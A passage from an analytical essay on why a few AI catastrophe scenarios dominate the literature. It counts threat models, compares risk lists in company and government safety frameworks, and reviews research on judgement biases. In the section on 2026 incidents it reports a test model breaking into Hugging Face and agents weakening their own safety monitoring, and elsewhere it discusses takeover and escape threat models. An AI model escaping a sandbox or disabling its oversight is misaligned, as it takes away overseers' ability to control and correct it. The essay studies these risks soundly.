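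The panel's make-up is also a reason for some caution. Participants judged their own expertise, some volunteered through a public form, and 79 percent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record did. This gives more reason to doubt how high the estimates are than how evenly the experts spread their concern.

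### Two measures of concentration

"No scenario dominated" is a loose description, and two simple measures can make it more exact. The effective number of types shows how many equally common types would be as concentrated as the set at hand:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

In an invented example, a researcher sorts 20 scenarios into five types, which contain 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 scenarios. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.415, and 1 ÷ 0.415 is about 2.4, so the set is as concentrated as one with about 2.4 equally common types. The 0.415 is also the probability of getting the same type twice if the researcher picks a scenario at random, puts it back and picks again.

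The other measure concerns what is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next scenario will belong to a type nobody has yet recorded:

probability of an unseen type = types seen exactly once ÷ number of scenarios

In the invented example this is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent. The calculation works because all but two of the 20 scenarios share a type with at least one other. A researcher who had collected every scenario except one chosen at random would therefore have a 10 percent chance of finding that the missing one was of a new type.

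The Good-Turing estimate assumes that scenarios are independent draws from a stable source. Writers who copy one another break this assumption, and because a copied scenario appears twice instead of once, copying can make a set look more complete than it is. The estimate also concerns only the next scenario that someone writes, so it can be zero even when a catastrophe that the whole profession overlooks remains possible.

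The first formula gives an effective number of about 5.8 for the Repository's seven domains and about 19 for its 24 subdomains, using the published percentages, which are rounded. The risks are spread very evenly, partly because Slattery and colleagues designed the categories to fit the risks they had collected. They started with a taxonomy of risks from language models and revised it, adding a domain for AI system safety because so many risks didn't fit any existing domain. The Good-Turing estimate would mean little here, since a scheme built to fit a collection will have few types that don't appear in that collection.

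### Twelve well-known threat models

Counting catastrophe scenarios requires detailed threat models and a coding scheme that includes speed. The table below attempts such a count with twelve well-known examples. Several were mentioned earlier: Bostrom's scenario, both parts of Christiano's essay, Andrew Critch's Production Web (2021), AI 2027, the perfect storm, gradual disempowerment, and the section on rogue AI by Hendrycks and colleagues.

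In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system built with current methods would wipe out humanity. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for AI takeover into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. In a 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra describes a company that trains a model by rewarding behaviour its staff approve of, and argues that many copies of the model would eventually seize control of their own rewards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, is about how a small group of people could use AI to take over a state.

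A threat model counts as sudden if less than about a year passes between the first large-scale harm and the point of no return, and gradual if several years pass. Copies of one system that act together count as one system. The entry for intent is whoever aims to seize control or do harm, or "nobody" if no one does. An asterisk marks a debatable classification.

| Threat model | Speed | Systems | Whose intent |
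|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Sudden | One | AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Sudden | One | AI |
| Cotra (2022) | Sudden | One | AI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, rogue AI (2023) | Sudden* | One* | AI |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Sudden | One* | AI |
| Carlsmith (2022) | Sudden* | Many* | AI |
| Christiano, part two (2019) | Sudden | Many | AI |
| Davidson and colleagues (2025) | Sudden | One* | People |
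| Christiano, part one (2019) | Gradual | Many | Nobody |
| Critch, Production Web (2021) | Gradual | Many | Nobody |
| Kasirzadeh, perfect storm (2024) | Gradual* | Many | Nobody |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Gradual | Many | Nobody |

The coding allows 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and one can imagine a scenario for each. The 12 threat models fall into only four combinations, with counts of 5, 4, 2 and 1. The squared counts add up to 46, so the effective number of types is 144 ÷ 46, or about 3.1. One combination appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another threat model would have a new combination is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 percent.

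These twelve accounts are a hand-picked sample, so they illustrate the method but cannot show how common any type is in the literature. Adding three accounts of terrorists using AI to start a pandemic would raise the share driven by human intent from one in twelve to four in fifteen. The twelve are also not independent, since Kulveit and colleagues wrote after Christiano and Critch had described gradual routes to losing control.

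The results also depend on debatable classifications. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on how fast events move. If his report is classified as "gradual" instead, the effective number barely changes, from 3.1 to 3.3, but the Good-Turing estimate triples to 25 percent, because his report and part two of Christiano's essay each become the only scenario of their type. Classifying the perfect storm as "sudden", because of its abrupt ending, gives an effective number of 3.6 and a Good-Turing estimate of 17 percent. With so few scenarios, the effective number is fairly stable, but the estimate of unseen types is close to useless.

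The threat models in the table look reasonably varied on any single dimension, but certain values occur together. Six involve one system and six involve many, and a third are gradual. Every gradual threat model involves many systems and isn't driven by anyone's intent, and every one driven by AI intent is sudden. None describes a government that deliberately uses AI to tighten its control over 20 years, or a single system that gathers power over the same period.

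Intentional harm by people is also less common in these threat models than in the lists or the experts' answers. It drives one of the twelve, whereas the most common cause of harm in the Repository is people deliberately misusing AI after its release. The Delphi panel was most concerned about weapons and power centralization. The way the threat models were selected explains some of this difference, since work on misuse is usually organized by weapon or type of attack and seldom produces a single famous story.

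Most of the twelve threat models also assume generally capable AI, as Clarke and Martin's seven stories did. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) complains, without giving a count, that many proposed scenarios assume AI at or above human level. The table fits this claim well, since only the perfect storm clearly works with less capable systems. If the coding had included capability, eleven of the twelve might have received the same code.

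### Documents, citations, money and news

The Repository, the surveys and the table measure different things, and none measures everything that "attention" could mean. For example, counting citations can give a different result from counting documents. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents in their collection, using Google Scholar figures from November 2025. The most cited, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, had 1,106 citations, about five times as many as the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues.

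Combining that list with the team's coding of each document gives a rough measure of how citations are distributed across subjects. None of the six most cited documents mentions AI pursuing its own goals. Seven of the 20 do, and they have about 20 percent of the group's citations, whereas 49 percent of all the documents mention the subject. By this measure, the subject most likely to include takeover scenarios gets less attention than a count of documents suggests. But people cite a taxonomy for many reasons, and researchers who work on takeover would be more likely to cite Bostrom or Carlsmith, whose work is not in the collection.

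Funding and staffing would be better evidence of what the field works on, but neither Slattery and colleagues nor Saeri and colleagues counted grants or researchers by type of scenario. Fifty people funded to study one threat model could produce fewer documents than five academics writing taxonomies. Grants would also be hard to sort by scenario, because work on making AI systems easier to inspect might help against takeover, misuse and malfunction alike.

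These studies don't count news coverage or readership by scenario either. In the table, a book for general readers and a technical report each get one row. Judging the complaint that the public and politicians hear about only one kind of catastrophe requires knowing how many people each account reaches.

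## Which scenarios companies and governments prepare for

AI companies and governments prepare for only a few of the risks in the literature, and their choices overlap heavily. Most plan for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. None of the lists compared below has a category for the slow decline in human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The lists in force

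The nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve AI companies' safety frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine. These are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new safeguards.

Three companies' frameworks matter most here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used its capability levels in October. OpenAI promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, but was still applying the framework's thresholds in September.

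The European Union's code of practice, which companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four systemic risks that they must assess. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The UK ranks national emergencies of all kinds in a public risk register, which draws on a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK row in the table is based on Mengesha and colleagues.

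| Document | AI risks named | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research in key fields | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
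| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Severe harm |
| EU code of practice | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by AI without human oversight; AI evading its developer's or user's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
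| UK risk registers | AI as a "chronic driver", a long-running pressure, with no acute AI emergency | No emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year |

Chemical and biological weapons appear in every row except the UK's. Of the other five rows, only Anthropic's omits cyberattacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's policy described dangerous cyber abilities but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to act on the results. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic ignores the danger, since it describes the policy as incomplete by design and handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

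A company's list of risks can also vary between its documents. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. A year later it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The newer document includes harmful manipulation because the code does. The legal requirement has so far changed the list more than the preparations. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and the framework sets tiers of dangerous ability for the other three risks but not for manipulation.

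### Misuse outnumbers takeover

The table contains 18 risks, excluding the UK entries, and 11 of them are mainly about people using AI to cause harm. The division is slightly imprecise, because OpenAI also requires protection against a misaligned model that carries out cyberattacks on its own. But the count is hard to reconcile with the complaint that planners think only about sudden takeover, which none of the lists includes as such.

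The other seven risks are closer to it. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers AI systems that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by interfering with how a company trains their successors. In the EU code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This could range from one runaway program to the end of human government.

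All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's applies if the rate of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's highest threshold applies if, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it worries that new dangers would appear faster than people could find and fix them. Bostrom's scenario starts in much the same way, so fear of takeover probably helped put these thresholds on the lists, even though they describe only the scenario's first steps.

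The lists are more uniform in the kind of event they describe. Nearly every entry concerns something a particular model could do, or help a person do, that would lead to an identifiable disaster. SB 53 makes this explicit by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A hypothetical 10 percent increase caused by AI would add $50 billion a year in damage, but if that damage came from thousands of small thefts, none of them would meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

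The 18 risks fit roughly into four of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' repository: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and influence, AI pursuing its own goals, and dangerous capabilities. The average document in the repository covers twice as many. Some of this narrowness is deliberate, since the frameworks are meant only for severe risks. But that does not explain why no list has a category for power concentration, which ranked second among the top concerns of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed. The lists also have no category for war between states over AI or for the simultaneous failure of many systems.

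There are partial exceptions. Anthropic recommends that developers with highly automated research show that insiders, including the chief executive, could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. This would block one route to an AI-enabled coup, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it alone. Google DeepMind notes that automated research could worsen "structural risks", but sets no separate threshold for them. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks tests for such a concentration.

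### How a risk gets onto a list

OpenAI publishes five criteria that a risk must meet to become a "Tracked Category", with regular tests and thresholds. The table shows how they apply to biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks, and to the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The right-hand column is an illustration, not OpenAI's assessment.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Gradual loss of control |
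|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a traceable path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes, if Kulveit and colleagues are right |
| Measurable: tests of a model's abilities closely track the danger | Yes | No, because it depends on how firms and governments use AI |
| Severe: it meets the scale of harm in the framework | Yes | Unclear, because powerless people might be alive and prosperous |
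| Net new: nobody could cause it with the tools available in 2021 | Yes, at the scale or cost AI would allow | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes, if the loss is permanent |

The last criterion allows for harm that arrives slowly but cannot be undone, so slowness alone would not keep gradual loss of control off the list. The main obstacle is that this risk is hard to measure. A laboratory can test whether a model gives a novice useful advice about growing a pathogen, but not how likely it is that governments will have stopped depending on their citizens for taxes ten years later.

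Companies can leave even an obviously severe risk out of the categories they track because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked categories to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It put autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, on the same list because the threat models were not mature enough. It dropped persuasion because the harms did not fit its criteria, and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

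The same preference is built into the arithmetic that Anterola and colleagues propose for comparing companies' thresholds on misuse. For each method of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts, a 2 percent success rate and $5 million of damage per success give $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $225 million, so AI is responsible for $125 million. The company can then ask whether that is too much. For gradual loss of control there is nothing to put in place of N, because nobody is attempting anything.

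But companies can list a risk without a reliable estimate of its harm. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a numerical limit, although all three companies track the danger. To list a risk, the companies seem to need a test result that can trigger a decision.

A company's promise to halt development at a stated level of ability is easier to check than a promise to take AI risk seriously. Under its framework, OpenAI judged on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. A similar test for gradual loss of control is hard to imagine, and one company's decision to withhold a model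 would not stop firms from replacing their staff with a competitor's model.

If companies are badly placed to deal with slow, society-wide risks, the job falls to governments. UK officials, at least, treat AI as a long-running pressure, which is closer to the gradual accounts than the companies' lists are. But they are weaker on sudden events. Mengesha and colleagues argue that risk registers exclude novel AI emergencies by definition, because officials need a likelihood estimate and look only a short way ahead.

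These emergencies probably exceed the likelihood floor. Even the lowest estimates from Saeri and colleagues' experts, about 5 percent by 2030, come to roughly 1 percent a year, a thousand times the UK's floor. The two-year horizon is a more serious barrier to including them, and so is the difficulty of defending any one estimate when experts disagree so widely.

### What went wrong in 2026

The year's incidents are a partial check on whether these lists include the right dangers. In the best-known incident, during testing at OpenAI, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

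OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event and warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. The failure was in deciding when this scenario applied, so planning for a broader set of scenarios would not have helped.

In September OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' misbehaviour, starting with six cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Later that month it described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This behaviour matches another entry on OpenAI's research list, "Undermining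 Safeguards". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during tests.

These events are small examples of the loss of control included in the lists. They support including it, but they provide little evidence about whether it would grow into a takeover. In several cases, the agents appear to have been pursuing an assigned task too persistently. OpenAI has offered this as a possible explanation for the weakened monitoring, while admitting that it had no satisfying one.

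The lists also anticipated the autumn's cyberattacks, though the companies' safeguards were less well suited to stopping them. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new kinds of attack. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold, called High, describes almost exactly this danger of existing attacks at greater volume. But many of the attackers used illegally resold access or cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. A company's framework for releasing its own best model does not restrict other developers' open models.

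The deadliest event is the one that least resembles the scenarios on the lists. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. AI's role is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system helped select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

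Even if AI contributed to the strike on the school, SB 53 probably would not cover it. The strike killed more than 50 people, but the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A targeting mistake that a human approved would also fit none of the three kinds of incident in the law's definition, since nobody used AI to build a weapon of mass destruction and no model acted unsupervised or escaped. The companies' lists also have no category for military mistakes made with AI. This is a gap, but adding the strike to a list of catastrophes would not by itself show how AI could cause a far larger disaster.

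The record of the year's incidents is a biased sample, which is a reason not to redraw the lists to match it. OpenAI's 19 cases partly reflect its decision to publish them, and a company that published nothing would look safer. The record is also more likely to include agents breaking into a data portal, which leaves logs and angry victims, than a ministry relying more on AI advice each year, which leaves neither.

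The absence of a global catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. Suppose, for illustration, that one person thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent. The first person's estimate implies a 66 percent chance of four years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies 96 percent. Four such years therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1, assuming the yearly chance stays constant while AI becomes more capable.

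Incidents are more useful for judging individual steps in a scenario. The Hugging Face breach makes it more credible that a model could escape from a test environment, a step that many takeover scenarios require. No incident has shown whether an escaped model would then seek power and succeed. Most steps in a gradual loss of control would never appear as incidents, because each would be a business or government decision that worked as intended.

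## Why a few scenarios come to dominate

Researchers may concentrate on a few AI catastrophes because those are the most dangerous, or because some stories are easier to remember, believe and repeat. Psychologists have tested several habits of judgement that could lead people to favour such stories. Their subjects judged words, elections, floods and medical procedures rather than AI, so applying the results to threat models is an extrapolation.

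### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. A later project, Many Labs 3, found the same error among about 2,900 participants, according to the *Availability* entry in FORRT's database of replications.

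In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. The closest parallel in AI is counting threat models from memory. Someone who remembers *Superintelligence* and AI 2027 but has forgotten a dozen obscure papers could overestimate how much of the literature is about takeover. Critics who complain of clustering could make this mistake as easily as anyone.

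In Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was likelier to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference in either experiment. This is modest evidence that imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier. It may not apply to people who study AI takeover for years, because the students spent only a short time on the task and long-term study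 also exposes people to objections.

Vividness seems to matter too. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe an experiment by Karyn Riddle in which students watched television programmes that varied in how much violence they showed and how vividly. Those who saw the most vivid violence gave higher estimates of real-world crime.

Psychologists disagree about whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the task was hard. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias could fully explain 200 significant results of this kind, and that the only registered replication supports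 this explanation. The dispute matters for anyone trying to broaden a set of scenarios because, if ease matters more, planners who struggle to invent a tenth gradual catastrophe could conclude that gradual catastrophes are unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely a unique event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it, and that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others, especially those with different endings. This is the idea that bears most directly on clustering, though their 1973 experiments did not test it. They also expected people to use the simplest stories, in which most things stay the same. If they were right, someone who has absorbed a takeover story would find it harder to invent a different catastrophe and would be inclined to change only a detail or two.

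### More detail, less probability

In one experiment on scenarios for their 1983 paper *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. But two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

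They found the same pattern among 245 students, who gave a 2.2 percent probability to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 percent to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. A causal link between the events seems to matter, and threat models consist largely of causal links. In a question about a health survey, 58 percent of students wrongly thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, 29 percent made the same error.

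But the Poland result has another explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question. Those asked only about the suspension may never have thought of an invasion, while the others were given a plausible reason for a break in relations. The lower estimate could then be the mistaken one, because the people who gave it had failed to imagine how a suspension might happen. By the same reasoning, a detailed takeover story could correct an estimate that was too low.

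*Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) avoids this problem because each participant estimated every probability. It surveyed 215 specialist doctors about two-step events in their own fields. Obstetricians, for example, estimated the chance that a badly positioned baby would turn during labour, the chance that it could then be delivered vaginally, and the overall chance of a vaginal delivery. Of the doctors surveyed, 78 percent thought the whole sequence was at least as likely as one of its steps. On average, their estimates for the whole sequence were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the product of their estimates for the two steps. Asking about the separate steps first did not significantly reduce the error. This is better evidence for the danger in threat models than the Poland study, because the experts misjudged sequences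 even when they had considered each step.

The effect isn't universal. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated two well-known tests with 1,032 people online. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. On average, one group estimated that 10 of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and another estimated that 19 were feminist bank tellers. But for James, a college dropout from a family of artists, the average estimates were 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republican artists, so the error did not appear. Psychologists have no generally accepted explanation for the effect, according to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, and some think people misunderstand the wording of the questions.

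If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A reader who agrees that each step is likely could easily come away thinking that the whole scenario will probably happen.

The conjunction fallacy could explain why people find a particular story convincing, but not why takeover stories would be more popular than others, since gradual stories can be just as detailed. Some people who worry about takeover also know about the fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the Poland study in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add impressive details to their predictions.

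### Many routes to one outcome

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one route to disaster, which can be far lower than the probability of the disaster if other routes also lead there. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several would be enough. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI uses a conjunctive model, while Nate Soares argued in a 2022 essay that the routes to AI catastrophe are disjunctive.

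Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objects that most discussion of the risk assumes roughly one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The full paper, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, explores alternatives at each stage. An AI could become dangerously capable in several ways, gain the freedom to act in several others, and turn against people at different points. It might need only one crucial ability rather than general superintelligence, and there might be many AI systems instead of one. Sotala's essay *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one, people gradually hand over power because doing so benefits them. An AI that had gained power this way might later find a faster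 route to much more, so a gradual takeover can become a sudden one.

If n routes are independent and each has probability p, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows this for the ten-step story, using invented numbers. In the last row, the routes share their first five steps and then separate.

| Routes to catastrophe (invented numbers) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One route with ten steps, each 80 percent likely | 11% |
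| Five independent routes of the same kind | 43% |
| Five routes that share their first five steps | 28% |

Adding routes raises the total probability less when the routes share steps. The five shared steps have a joint probability of 33 percent, so the total cannot exceed that, however many different endings are added. Many takeover stories share steps, such as developers building an AI with unwanted goals and then failing to notice. As the EA Forum entry notes, real disasters mix both forms, and much of the disagreement about takeover is about how many steps the routes to it share.

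Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who reason from scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. The same person could therefore overrate one famous takeover story and underrate takeover as a whole. Gradual loss of control is at least as likely to be underrated, because it could happen through thousands of separate decisions. Sotala's argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses takeover because one version of it is improbable, but it does not justify studying only that version.

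### Missing branches

Engineers often list the ways a system could fail in a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into possible causes and those into narrower ones. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw a version with three of the named branches removed.

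Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full tree assign 40 failures to the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 5 to "all other problems". Mechanics who see the shorter tree should then assign 45 to "all other problems". But people were quite insensitive to what the shorter tree left out. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important.

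A list of AI risks could mislead readers in two ways. If it leaves out war over AI, readers may not think of that risk, and if it divides takeover into fast, slow and multi-system versions, takeover may seem more important. The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers may have had the second problem, since three of its five named scenarios involved misaligned AI. But respondents gave "something else" the highest median estimate, so they at least remembered that the list was incomplete.

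### Attention that attracts attention

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) built a fault tree for a type of scenario in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and causes a catastrophe. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold, including that attempts to contain the AI fail and that nothing deters it from doing harm. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm, but say that this type has received "considerable scholarly and popular attention, enough to merit its own dedicated treatment".

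Existing discussion also influenced what counts as a catastrophe in the model. Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself catastrophic. They call this assumption contestable and adopt it partly because much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively makes it too. So the permanent but comfortable powerlessness that some later writers fear is not a catastrophe in their tree. They also took the tree's structure from published literature, so a danger nobody had written about was unlikely to become a branch.

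Working this way is reasonable, because a model is more useful if people already care about its subject, and published arguments give the modeller something to check. But if many researchers choose their subjects like this, a small early lead can grow. Suppose that a field begins with one paper on takeover and one on gradual decline, and each new author picks an existing paper at random and writes another on the same subject. In this process, known as a Pólya urn, takeover's share of the papers eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. There is a 40 percent chance that one of the two subjects ends up with more than 80 percent of the papers, even if both deserve equal attention.

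The urn model exaggerates the imbalance, because real authors also respond to evidence and get bored with crowded subjects. But it shows that a literature can become lopsided even when nobody is biased and the scenarios are equally dangerous. Institutions can add to the imbalance. AI companies do so by preferring risks they can test, and Pentagon bureaucracies did so for their own reasons.

### A clear culprit and a clear moment

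Some catastrophes are also easier to tell as stories. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, observe that researchers often describe existential risks as having a single origin and a concrete path to human extinction. A pandemic or a hostile AI fits this description. Liu and colleagues consider it unhelpful to focus on "explosive" catastrophes that could kill everyone at once, and want researchers to study vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let a shock do lasting damage, and exposures, which determine who or what is in its path.

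They also warn that efforts to reduce direct dangers could make societies more vulnerable to indirect ones. For example, a government that put all advanced AI in one secure laboratory to prevent an escape might create a single point of failure, or give a future dictator a convenient tool. Their argument is conceptual, so it gives a reason to look for such weaknesses but doesn't show how often they lead to catastrophe.

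An experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper may help to explain why threat models with a culprit are appealing. They described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above drug addiction. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. The motive made the murder seem likelier, although it ruled out every murder committed for another reason. A hostile AI has a motive, such as preventing people from switching it off, whereas nobody wants the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Readers may therefore find takeover easier to believe, but the experiment concerned one human suspect, so it is only weak evidence about how people judge rival accounts of civilization's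 end.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such habits in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and published the results as *AI Going Rogue?* in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They found that most of the papers described AI in human terms, often as a competitor, and that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so dramatic papers were bound to be common in the sample. The sample also left out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place.

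They argue that stories of hostile takeover increasingly shape policy. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed a warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These examples show that advocates' language reached politicians, but they are weaker evidence that stories of sudden takeover did, because a warning of extinction does not specify how it would happen. Companies and lawmakers went on to list mostly risks of misuse, which suggests that takeover stories have influenced speeches more than rules.

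### Dismissing the unfamiliar

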